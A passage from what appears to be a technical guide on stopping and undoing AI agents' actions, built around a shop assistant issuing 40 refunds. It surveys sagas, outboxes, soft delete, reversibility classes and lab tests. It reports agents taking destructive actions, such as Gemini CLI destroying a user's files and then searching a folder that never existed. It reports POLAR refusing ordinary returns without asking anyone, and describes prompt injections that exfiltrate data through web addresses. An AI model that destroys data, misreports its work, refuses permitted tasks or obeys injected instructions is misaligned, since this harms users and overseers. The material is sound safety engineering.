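| The agent's program exits | One program has ended | Queued jobs, timers and remote tasks |
| The shop revokes a token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it, and operations already accepted |

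Zhu and Wang propose a fence at each system that can make a lasting change. After the stop, the payment system refuses any job that depends on the cancelled authorisation, even if it was queued earlier. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went through after cancellation alone, but a fence blocked it. Their protocol also gives a separate result when evidence is missing, so a system that fails to reply never counts as stopped.

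A fence has to distinguish one job from another. If the assistant uses the shared login "support", the shop can stop the refunds by disabling that login, but this also locks out three employees and the nightly script. If the assistant has its own credential and every queued refund carries a correlation identifier, the payment system can reject this job's refunds and continue processing the rest.

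### Forty refunds and a late stop

Suppose the shop adopts the proposal-only design for the 40 delayed orders. The assistant prepares one batch, and at 14:00 the manager sees 40 rows, each showing the customer, the delivery status, the refunds so far and the proposed 50 dollars. The total is 2,000 dollars. The system also stores the order's version number with each row. The manager approves this exact list, and her approval expires after 30 minutes.

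At 14:03, a colleague on the phone refunds order 1150, the ninth on the list, and its record moves from version 7 to version 8. At 14:05, ordinary code starts paying the refunds. It completes the first eight, finds that order 1150 has changed, sets it aside and continues. The manager then remembers that some of these customers have already received vouchers. She presses "stop" just after the twelfth payment, when the harness has sent the next refund request but the payment system has not yet responded.

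| State of the refunds | Number | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 12 | 600 |
| Set aside because the order changed | 1 | 50 |
| Sent, outcome unknown | 1 | 50 |
| Never sent | 26 | 1,300 |

The screen should show her these four lines. If it showed only "Stopped", she would have to guess whether the shop has paid out 600 dollars or 650, and she needs the payment system's own record to find out. Stopping should also withdraw her approval for the 26 refunds that never started. If she resumes, she needs a new preview, because more orders may have changed. The assistant should not email the 27 customers whose refunds the code set aside or never sent, and it should not email the customer whose refund has an unknown outcome until the shop has checked.

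The shop could instead have rejected the whole batch when order 1150 changed. That would be the right rule if the changes depended on each other, as they do when stock is moved from one warehouse to another. These refunds are independent, so rejecting the batch would have delayed refunds to 39 customers because of one telephone call.

A ten-minute outbox would have made more difference here. At two seconds each, the code would have placed all 39 remaining refunds in the outbox in 78 seconds and released none before 14:15. The manager's stop came less than half a minute after the code started, so it would have cancelled all of them before any money moved. The drawback is that on an ordinary day each customer would wait ten minutes longer.

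## Reversing an action: restoration, compensation and delay

When the manager pressed "stop", the shop had already paid 12 refunds totaling 600 dollars, and some of the customers also had vouchers. Whether the shop can get any of this back depends mostly on what it arranged before the refunds began.

### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. They suggest a rule for how freely an agent may act in each class.

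| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | An exact return to the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Ask for each action |
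| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Exact restoration (R1) has three conditions:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

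PocketOS met the condition about records because Railway held off-site backups, but only Railway's engineers could restore them, so the deletion is R3. An audit log has the same limitation if it shows a field's old value but the principal doesn't have permission to edit that field.

If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one, and a call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments, such as a file tool's preview option. Waghmare and Sufi want such rules to identify a safe form exactly instead of checking that nothing looks dangerous. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes.

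The classes describe calls that do what was requested, so they do not cover a refund tool that pays the wrong order because of a bug. They also describe how recoverable an action is, not how serious it is. A compensable payment can still bankrupt someone before the compensation arrives, so the shop needs separate limits on payment amounts.

### Classifying the support assistant's tools

| Tool | Class | Reason |
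|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | R0 | It only reads |
| `issue_refund` | R3 | The shop needs the customer's agreement to take the money back |
| `email_customer` | R4 | The customer may read the message |
| `close_account` | R3 | It removes the customer's access, and the warehouse may sell the items from cancelled orders |

The refund's classification is debatable. Charging the customer again is a form of compensation, which suggests R2, but R2 requires a known and limited cost, and the customer may refuse or may have cancelled the card. If the shop gave store credit instead, it could withdraw any unspent credit itself and would know its maximum loss, 50 dollars per customer. R2 would then be reasonable, and the manager could let the assistant issue up to 2,000 dollars in credit without asking again.

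The look-up on its own is R0, but it gives the assistant a customer's address, which a later call could send to someone else. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software can therefore raise to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the team has approved every destination.

Under the suggested rules, 40 of the job's 123 calls could run freely and the other 83 would need a person's decision. A person can arguably make 40 of those decisions at once by approving a list of exact refunds, as the manager did at 14:00.

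### Snapshots and journals

A snapshot is a copy of some state at one moment. The harness copies the order database before the assistant edits it, and if the edits are wrong, someone writes the copy back. Restoring a snapshot requires no understanding of what the assistant did, but it also undoes everyone else's work since the copy was made. If the harness takes a snapshot at 14:00, the assistant makes one wrong edit at 14:05, and staff make 30 correct edits by 15:00, restoring the snapshot then removes all 31 edits.

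A journal allows a narrower repair.

1. The assistant asks to change the delivery address on order 1182.
2. The database writes a journal entry with the order, the field, the old address and the new one.
3. The database makes the change.
4. To undo it, a program finds the entry and writes the old address back.

The 30 correct edits remain. But if a colleague has since corrected the same address, the program should leave it alone and ask a person, because writing the old value back would erase the correction.

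In *Remediation*, Vanlightly also recommends secure read-only backups and append-only logs, in which a correction is a new entry and bad data never overwrites good data. Making backups read-only is important for agents, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs agents' actions and offers two ways to undo a database change. With "versioning", the database leaves the change uncommitted until the user commits it or rolls it back. The database guarantees the rollback, but other users may have to wait. With "reversal", the change takes effect immediately, and the model generates a second operation that should cancel it. This avoids the wait, but the second operation may be wrong. The program can test both operations beforehand on a small imitation of the database. The model generates the imitation too, so a mistake about the real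 database could affect both the second operation and the test, and the test could pass anyway.

Snapshots and journals cover only the system that keeps them. If the assistant pays a refund at 14:05 and the shop later restores its order database to its 14:00 state, the order will show no refund, although the money has gone. The assistant may then pay it again. Before resuming work after a restore, the shop should compare the restored records with those in the payment system.

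### Staging with an outbox

An outbox avoids some of this by delaying outside effects until the rest of the task is ready. *Cordon* describes a design that combines an outbox with staging for local changes.

1. The harness opens one transaction for the whole task.
2. When the agent edits a file, Cordon applies the edit to a shadow copy. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can build on its own work, but nobody else sees the change.
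3. When the agent sends a message or a payment, Cordon puts it in the outbox. The entry holds the destination, the content, a link to the earlier results it came from, the state of its approval, an idempotency key and a release status.
4. Cordon checks the local changes and the waiting messages together.
5. If they pass, Cordon moves the changes into the real files and releases the approved messages. If they fail, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

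With the joint check in step 4, the shop can reject a refund together with the apology email that promises it.

Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it for an audit or for compensation. If the program crashes while releasing refunds, it may be unclear whether one of them went out. Cordon does not resend a dispatched message unless there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete, so a person may have to resolve some entries afterwards.

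The design also depends on every tool going through Cordon. When a plugin cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects its calls or records them as having crossed the boundary, and it cannot undo the calls that crossed.

Another limit is that a staged call has no real result yet. Suppose the shop gives the assistant a tool for booking couriers. While the booking sits in the outbox, the assistant has no tracking number to put in its email. When one outside action needs the result of another, the shop has to release them one at a time, and if one fails, the earlier ones remain in effect.

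### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a method for jobs of this kind. Their concern was long database jobs, which could lock records for hours while other users waited. They split the job into steps that each finish and release their records, and paired each step with a compensation. If the steps are a1 to an and the compensations are c1 to cn, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

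- a1, a2, …, an, if every step succeeds
- a1, …, aj, cj, …, c1, if the job stops after step j

The compensations run in reverse order, since a later step may depend on an earlier one. To reverse a finished job as well, the shop needs a compensation for the last step and runs all the compensations from cn back to c1.

Suppose the shop sends a replacement for the broken lamp.

| Step | Compensation |
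|---|---|
| a1: reserve a lamp | c1: return the lamp to stock |
| a2: charge 8 dollars for express delivery | c2: refund 8 dollars |
| a3: book a courier | c3: cancel the courier |

If no courier is available, a3 fails and the system runs c2, then c1. The lamp is back in stock and the customer has the 8 dollars back, but the bank statement shows both payments. If it was the last lamp, another shopper may have seen "sold out" and bought one elsewhere. To avoid locking the records, Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that other jobs can see a saga's partial results.

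A compensation has to work on the current state. In their example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. Suppose this raises the number of reservations from 60 to 61, and another traveller's booking then raises it to 62. The compensation should subtract one, giving 61. Writing back the original 60 would leave the other traveller's booking out of the count.

How much a compensation should include is partly a business decision. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may have caused the shop to reorder from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the reorder, whether to remove the name, and whether to give a refund or credit. Compensation guarantees a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one the shop would have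 reached without the sale.

A saga system logs the compensation for each step, with its parameters, as the step finishes. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), agent frameworks that prompt the model to recover leave it to infer the necessary data from the conversation and the tool descriptions. RAC instead identifies the compensating operation for each tool. Logging is safer because a harness that condenses a long conversation may drop details the compensation needs, such as a payment number.

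The agent also needs permission to compensate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy allowing an action under some condition should also allow the compensation if the condition stops being true. This is sensible for returning a lamp to stock, but it would go too far for refunds, because the manager's approval to refund 12 customers does not give the shop those customers' consent to charge their cards.

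Compensations can also fail, for example because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer fix the bug and run the compensation again. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical, because a saga locks no records while it waits. In the shop, however, a customer would be waiting for 8 dollars during the repair.

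After a failure, it is sometimes better to finish the job than to undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery and suggest it for jobs whose steps hardly affect each other, such as calculating interest on many bank accounts. The 40 refunds are a similar job. If the harness crashes after 12 correct refunds, it should check whether the thirteenth went through and then issue the rest. Reversing the 12 would mean asking customers to return money the shop owes them.

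### Soft delete

Soft delete builds a delay into the deletion itself.

1. The agent asks to delete a record.
2. The system marks the record as deleted and notes the time. Ordinary searches no longer show it.
3. Until the waiting period ends, anyone with permission can remove the mark, and the record reappears unchanged.
4. After the waiting period, a separate program destroys the data.

The agent should have no access to the program in step 4 or to the length of the waiting period. Otherwise it could delete a record and then empty the trash to free some space.

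The waiting period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour period, which Railway now applies to its API, an account that the assistant closes at 17:00 on Friday is permanently deleted at 17:00 on Sunday. If the support team works Monday to Friday, they won't have had a chance to notice. A week would be safer and needs only some extra storage.

Soft delete does not protect against overwriting. If an assistant replaces every customer's address with the same text, it has deleted no records, so there is no deletion mark to remove. Soft delete also covers only the record itself, so a reopened account comes back without its cancelled orders unless the shop has built a way to hold those too.

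### Why disclosure is different

These mechanisms act on data that the shop or its partners control and cannot make a person forget information. If the assistant emails one customer's address to another, the shop can delete its copy and ask the recipient to do the same, but the recipient has still read the address. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in class R4, even when the sender can delete the message later. A team cannot lower the class of a disclosure by documenting a reason, as it can for other actions.

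*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead classifies a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. Since the same tool can send either email, R4 is the safer class for the email tool as a whole.

Actions that trigger automatic notifications are harder to classify. Changing an order, for example, might cause the shop's system to text the customer. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a call by whether the order is recoverable and disregard the text, though they say the boundary needs clearer guidance. The shop should find out which of its systems send messages automatically, because restoring the order will not recall the text.

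### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues are interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They argue that what an agent can still change depends on which actions it has already taken, however capable its model is. They use four classes: I for actions that leave the world unchanged, R for reversible, K for compensable and X for irreversible. The reversibility ratio of a task T is

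ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

In these terms, `look_up_order` is in class I, while `issue_refund` and `email_customer` are in class K. `close_account` is currently also in class K at best. The shop's ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. If the shop built a soft delete that also held the cancelled orders and their stock, `close_account` would move to class R and the ratio would rise to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

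The ratio is easy to calculate but can be misleading. Zhai and colleagues use it to derive that a run of n calls should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. For the shop's 123 calls and a ratio of 0.25, that is about 92. The job has 83, because a third of its calls are look-ups. The estimate works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Adding four more read-only tools would also raise the shop's ratio from 0.25 to 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, without making any refund easier to recover.

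Their practical advice does not depend on the ratio. Even a better model cannot recall a settled payment, so they recommend changing the tools, either by adding compensating operations or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the job. For the 40 orders, the assistant could finish all the look-ups, then the refunds, and send the emails last. If the manager stops it during the refunds, no customer will have received an apology for the wrong amount.

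### Acting first or asking first

If undo is reliable, it may be better to let the agent act and then check the result. Patil and colleagues made an early case for this. They argue that people find it hard to judge code or a list of commands, and much easier to judge the result. They compare this to judging a cake, which is easier to do by tasting it than by reading the recipe. They concede that an audit report is different, because the reader may care more about how the auditor reached the result.

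GoEX undoes actions where possible and relies on "damage confinement" elsewhere. For calls to other companies' services, a model can propose the reverse operation, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one error may be too many for a production database, so they let developers supply tested pairs of operations instead. Damage confinement means limiting what the agent can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank. GoEX decided which service's credentials to release by checking whether the user's request contained the service's name, so a request that said "do not touch my bank" would also have passed the check.

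Restoring mistakes afterwards can take much less time than approving every change beforehand. Suppose the assistant tidies 1,000 delivery notes and gets 2% of them wrong. Approving each change at 20 seconds takes about five and a half hours, while restoring the 20 bad notes at five minutes each takes 100 minutes. But somebody has to find those 20. If that means reading all 1,000 notes, skipping approval saves no time, and if nobody looks until a parcel goes missing, the old versions may have expired.

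Acting first therefore suits R1 actions whose errors are easy to spot within the undo period, but it is better to ask before issuing refunds, sending emails or closing accounts, even though each question takes someone's time. Undo is also still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

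A system can also check whether an action can be undone before running it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people list which tools reverse which others and what is lost in each reversal. Before each change, a program searches this list for a sequence that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and any external side effect makes the score zero. The program refuses the call if the score is below 0.8.

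They tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains for weaker models on the airline tasks. gpt-oss-120B's score on the retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213 because the program refused actions without ever asking a person for permission. This suggests that a shop shouldn't simply block every action it can't undo, because many of those actions are part of the assistant's job.

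The agent that made a mistake may be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder and did not notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files into the missing folder, destroying them one by one. When asked to undo this, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. Ordinary code that reverses actions from a journal does not depend on the agent's account of what happened.

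### MCP's annotations

A harness needs each tool's class to apply rules like these. MCP's four hints, which the protocol calls annotations, are an obvious source of that information.

| Annotation | Default | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Retry after a failure if true |
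| `openWorldHint` | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project was designing these annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it cannot trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each application decide how far to trust the server. In March, the project reported that many servers provided no annotations and that no application showed them in its approval prompts. Five proposals for further annotations were open at the time, several of them about trust and sensitive data.

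Even accurate annotations do not specify which operation would undo a call, who may run it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Railway's volume deletion would have been labelled "destructive" both when it took effect immediately and when customers had 48 hours to reverse it.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi compared annotations with their own classes. They drafted a registry, with AI assistance, of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

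| Class | Share of the registry | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 62% | 333 |
| R1, restorable | 6% | 31 |
| R2, compensable | 3% | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | 7% | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 21% | 115 |

Most of the tools in the registry only read data. Of the 203 that change something, the registry rates 57% as irreversible and only 15% as restorable. These percentages count tools, so they do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

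The researchers then translated annotations into classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool that deals with the outside world becomes R4. Of the rest, destructive tools become R3 and non-destructive ones R1. No combination of annotations gives R2, because annotations cannot express compensation.

They could check annotations for 481 of the tools. The annotations and the registry agreed on the class of 363 tools and differed on 118. The annotations gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. A class that is too high leads to an unnecessary question, which would happen for 41 tools if the harness asks from R2 upwards. It is more dangerous for the class to be too low, because a call can then run without the question that the registry requires. This would happen for 20 tools, 14 of which the registry rates irreversible.

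The registry may be wrong in some of these cases. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. This was not an independent check, and the two researchers attribute part of the difference to unsettled questions, such as whether a possible notification counts as disclosure.

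The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. The review included all 31 R1 tools and left only one in that class, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. A team that wants an agent to act without asking should therefore treat "restorable" as a claim about its own systems and test the restoration before relying on it.

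## Laboratory tests of undo

Waghmare and Sufi tested some of their registry's claims by carrying out actions, undoing them and comparing the results with the starting state. They picked cases that seemed likely to expose problems, so their counts show how an undo can fail but not how often.

### Restoring a file that a colleague has edited

In the file experiment, a program saved a copy of a text file and then made the agent's edit. In some trials, a colleague's edit followed. The program then tried one of three ways to undo the agent's edit:

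- Whole-file rollback writes the saved copy back.
- Guarded rollback does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-file rollback | Guarded rollback | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edit | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 |
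| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 |

The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so each "4 of 4" is closer to one result than to four. In another scenario, the program could not save a copy before the agent's edit, and it withheld the edit every time.

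Whole-file rollback always restored the starting file exactly, so a test that only compared the result with the saved copy would have passed every trial, including the eight in which rollback destroyed a colleague's work. A team therefore needs to test both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's later changes remain.

### Git, databases and browser tabs

The next experiment used six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi tested 16 situations, each with two sets of text, and repeating the whole experiment gave the same results.

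The registry rates a Git commit, which records a set of changes, as restorable (R1), because a "soft reset" takes back the latest commit without touching the files. The reset worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is pending. Without those markers, the next commit would not record that the two lines had joined. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset took back the colleague's commit, because it was now the latest, and left the agent's in place.

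In the database, the agent created a table and the undo step dropped it. If someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A guarded version detected the new row and did not drop the table.

Undoing a changed value worked better. The test program saved the old value and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. This restored the row the agent had changed when a colleague had edited a different row, and left it alone when the colleague had edited the same row. The database's `ROLLBACK` command did nothing because the tool had committed the change before it returned.

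The browser experiment tested whether an unsaved draft could be recovered after its tab was closed. Reopening the tab restored the text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally recovered the draft in all three. Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window and Safari ran on an ordinary desktop, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Even so, the name "close tab" isn't enough to determine whether the action is reversible, because that depends on the page, the browser and how someone tries to recover the draft.

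### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also examined whether the classes would make a harness ask for approval at the right moments. In 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public benchmarks, they counted the calls for which different rules would have required a request for approval. Of these runs, 949 contained a prompt injection planted by the benchmark. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

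| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard uses the classes R0 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the guard also requests approval before each call that could send data out. It covered 11 more attacks than requesting approval before any change, with only nine more requests.

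All 11 depend on counting a web visit as a call that could send data out. This is reasonable because requesting a page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can inject an instruction to put private data in that address. If a team treats web visits as ordinary reading, the advantage disappears.

The change in requests also varied between simulated environments. Requests rose from 34 to 47 in the 21 ordinary runs set in a simulated Slack workspace, but fell by four in simulated office work. All 11 additional attacks also occurred in the Slack runs. A team whose agent browses often can therefore expect a larger increase than the overall 0.5%, unless it approves a list of trusted sites in advance.

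Either rule would interrupt people often. Under the session guard, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. The replay doesn't show how people would respond to these requests, and they might approve an attack or refuse a legitimate call.

### YoloFS: letting the agent see and undo its changes

The experiments so far tested undo methods without an agent deciding whether to use them. Zhong and colleagues put that decision to an agent in their tests of YoloFS, the filesystem they built after studying 290 reports of damage. It works as follows:

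1. The agent's commands run on a YoloFS view of the computer's files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the real file alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file.
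5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. A "formatter", for example, also deleted documentation. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read beforehand, and others were compiled programs without source code. The researchers did not hint that the agent should look for damage.

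Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. GitHub's Copilot did the same, though it asked about a different task. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In one of these, it ran the formatter, saw that two documents were missing and two source files had been rewritten, restored the previous snapshot, and only then read the script.

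In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. Zhong and colleagues count these three as "user-correctable" because the changes were still waiting for review. But no user took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have caught the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is easier to overlook in a large project.

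The researchers then gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Permission requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The difference between 99% and 98% is about one task, so YoloFS neither helped nor hurt the agent's success. Most of the reduction in requests came from files inside the project, where YoloFS made none and Claude Code on its own made 0.8 per task. The count excludes the final review, which also takes time and is the user's only chance to reject damage that the agent has accepted. Codex matched YoloFS's low number of requests by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when one had to run outside it. In the 11 destructive tasks, Codex's requests showed the command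 but not the hidden damage.

### Cordon and POLAR

Cordon also holds changes back, but adds an outbox for messages and checks a whole task before releasing anything. *Cordon* reports a test on 45 workflows, each designed to end in a harmful action such as leaking a password or deleting many files. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped the action before it happened in all 45, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped it in 14.

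In one workflow, a helper command quietly added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The request to run the command looked harmless, but Cordon could inspect the resulting change in its staging area. This is good evidence for checking effects as well as requests. The perfect score is less informative, because the same researchers wrote Cordon's rules, the workflows and the stand-ins for its competitors. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without attacks, Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate, which went from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. When a person approved every risky action, the average workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26.

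A separate test compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands that developers often use for the same purpose. It ran 15 trials of scripted failures, undid each one and checked whether the interrupted task could continue.

| Method | Typical rollback time | Typical number of differences left | Tasks that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
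| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them, but the task still failed where the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't normally restore. It is therefore useful to try continuing the task as well as comparing files.

The evidence for POLAR, which refuses calls it can't find a way to reverse, is weaker. Its few gains in task scores may have little to do with reversibility. On the airline tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the full version raised the score by 0.080. Kang and colleagues also tested a version without any usable reversal rules, which refused nearly every change and raised the score by 0.087. A weak agent may do better on this benchmark just because it changes less.

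POLAR never carried out any of the reversals it found, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked. No one labeled its 1,745 refusals as right or wrong. The call it refused most often, 150 times with one model, was to return a delivered item, an ordinary request in a shop.

### Agents that roll themselves back

Some researchers use rollback to help an agent finish its task. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a reviewer checks the agent's progress at intervals, or whenever the agent reports that it is stuck. The reviewer is the same model with different instructions. If the attempt is failing, the system picks an earlier checkpoint, writes notes on what the agent has learned, and restores both the environment and the conversation to that point. The agent then continues with the notes.

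They tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that required tools. Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above that of the best competing method. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an agent without any recovery method succeeded 67.9% of the time. That rose to 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. An agent that rolls back without notes can repeat its mistake, and one that only keeps notes still has to work with whatever it has broken.

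*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 82 engineering tasks. With both models, the method worked better than either continuing from the damaged state or starting over. It restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it does not undo network requests or calls to other services.

An assistant that returns to a checkpoint from before a refund may pay the refund again, because the checkpoint has no record of it. The same might happen after the order database is restored. The harness should keep its record of payments and messages outside the checkpoint and show that record to the assistant after every rollback.

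### Changes interrupted halfway

Recovery is also harder when a fault occurs partway through a change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four workflows with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. It counted only trials in which the agent could complete the same job without a fault. When the fault came before the change began, about 77% of trials recovered, whichever recovery method the agent used. When it came halfway through, simply retrying recovered none of the 310 trials.

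Checking the system's state before retrying recovered 80 of 309, all in one cloud workflow. There, the check showed that the new version of a service was already running, so the agent only had to send traffic to it. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent needs both a way to see the damage and a permitted way to repair it.

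### Conditions that the tests leave out

In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the colleague always finished editing before the undo began. In a working shop, someone may save an order between the program's check and its write. The guards worked in these experiments, but they were not tested against simultaneous writes.

Nobody outside the experiments saw the changes, so no customer could have acted on, for example, a wrong delivery date before the program restored the right one.

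The faults were also simpler than real outages. Sah and colleagues injected one fault at a time into imitations of business systems. In a real outage, the database, backup service and login system may all fail together, and the instructions for restoring them may be on a server that is down.

The rollback tests used copies that the software had made shortly before, on systems the researchers controlled. They did not include a backup that had expired, that nobody had ever restored, or that only another company's engineers could reach. For a team with years of data, this is perhaps the most important omission. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours for its data because of the last problem, and a four-millisecond rollback in a laboratory does not show how long that kind of recovery takes.

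### A restore drill before launch

Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. To claim that a state can be restored, they say, a team needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for later work, and a boundary that keeps out irreversible effects. The shop could check all five itself in a drill on a realistic copy of its systems.

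1. Write down what the restore should bring back and what it can't, such as emails already sent.
2. Use the assistant's own credential to overwrite 20 delivery notes. Have it also issue one refund in the payment provider's test mode.
3. Have a colleague correct one of the 20 notes, change a different order and add a new one.
4. Ask the person who would be on duty at a weekend to repair the damage, using only their normal login and the written instructions. Time it from the first alert.
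5. Check that 19 notes have their old text and that the undo has left the twentieth, which the colleague corrected, for a person to decide.
6. Check separately that all three of the colleague's edits are still there.
7. Compare the order database with the payment provider's test account. The refund should appear in both before the assistant restarts.
8. Try to carry on with ordinary work, for example by looking up an order and changing it.

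The shop should then repeat the drill twice. In one run, the colleague keeps saving edits during the restore. In the other, someone stops the restore halfway and the person on duty has to finish it.

The shop should test its backups separately by restoring the oldest one it relies on to an empty machine, without using the account that holds the live database, and running a few queries whose answers it knows. The founder of DataTalks.Club now does part of this every night, but only with the latest backup.

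If the drill loses a colleague's edit, the shop shouldn't treat changes to delivery notes as restorable, and the assistant should ask before making them until someone has fixed the undo. If the repair takes six hours from the first alert, a four-hour soft delete is too short, even when somebody notices the mistake at once. The shop should repeat the drill whenever it changes the database, the backup provider or a plugin that writes to either.

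## Tests of agents given incomplete or malicious tool output

Many mistakes begin with a tool result that is incomplete, out of date or false, and there is less to repair if the agent notices the problem in time. Researchers test whether an agent notices by planting faults in otherwise normal tool results and recording what it does next.

### Five kinds of incomplete output

| Fault | Example in the shop | What the model receives |
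|---|---|---|
| Truncated list | The harness cuts a long list of orders to save space | The start of the list, perhaps ending mid-word |
| Missing pages | The order system keeps 15 of the 40 delayed orders for a second page | A tidy list of 25 orders |
| Stale data | The order system returns yesterday's delivery status | "Not delivered", for a parcel that arrived this morning |
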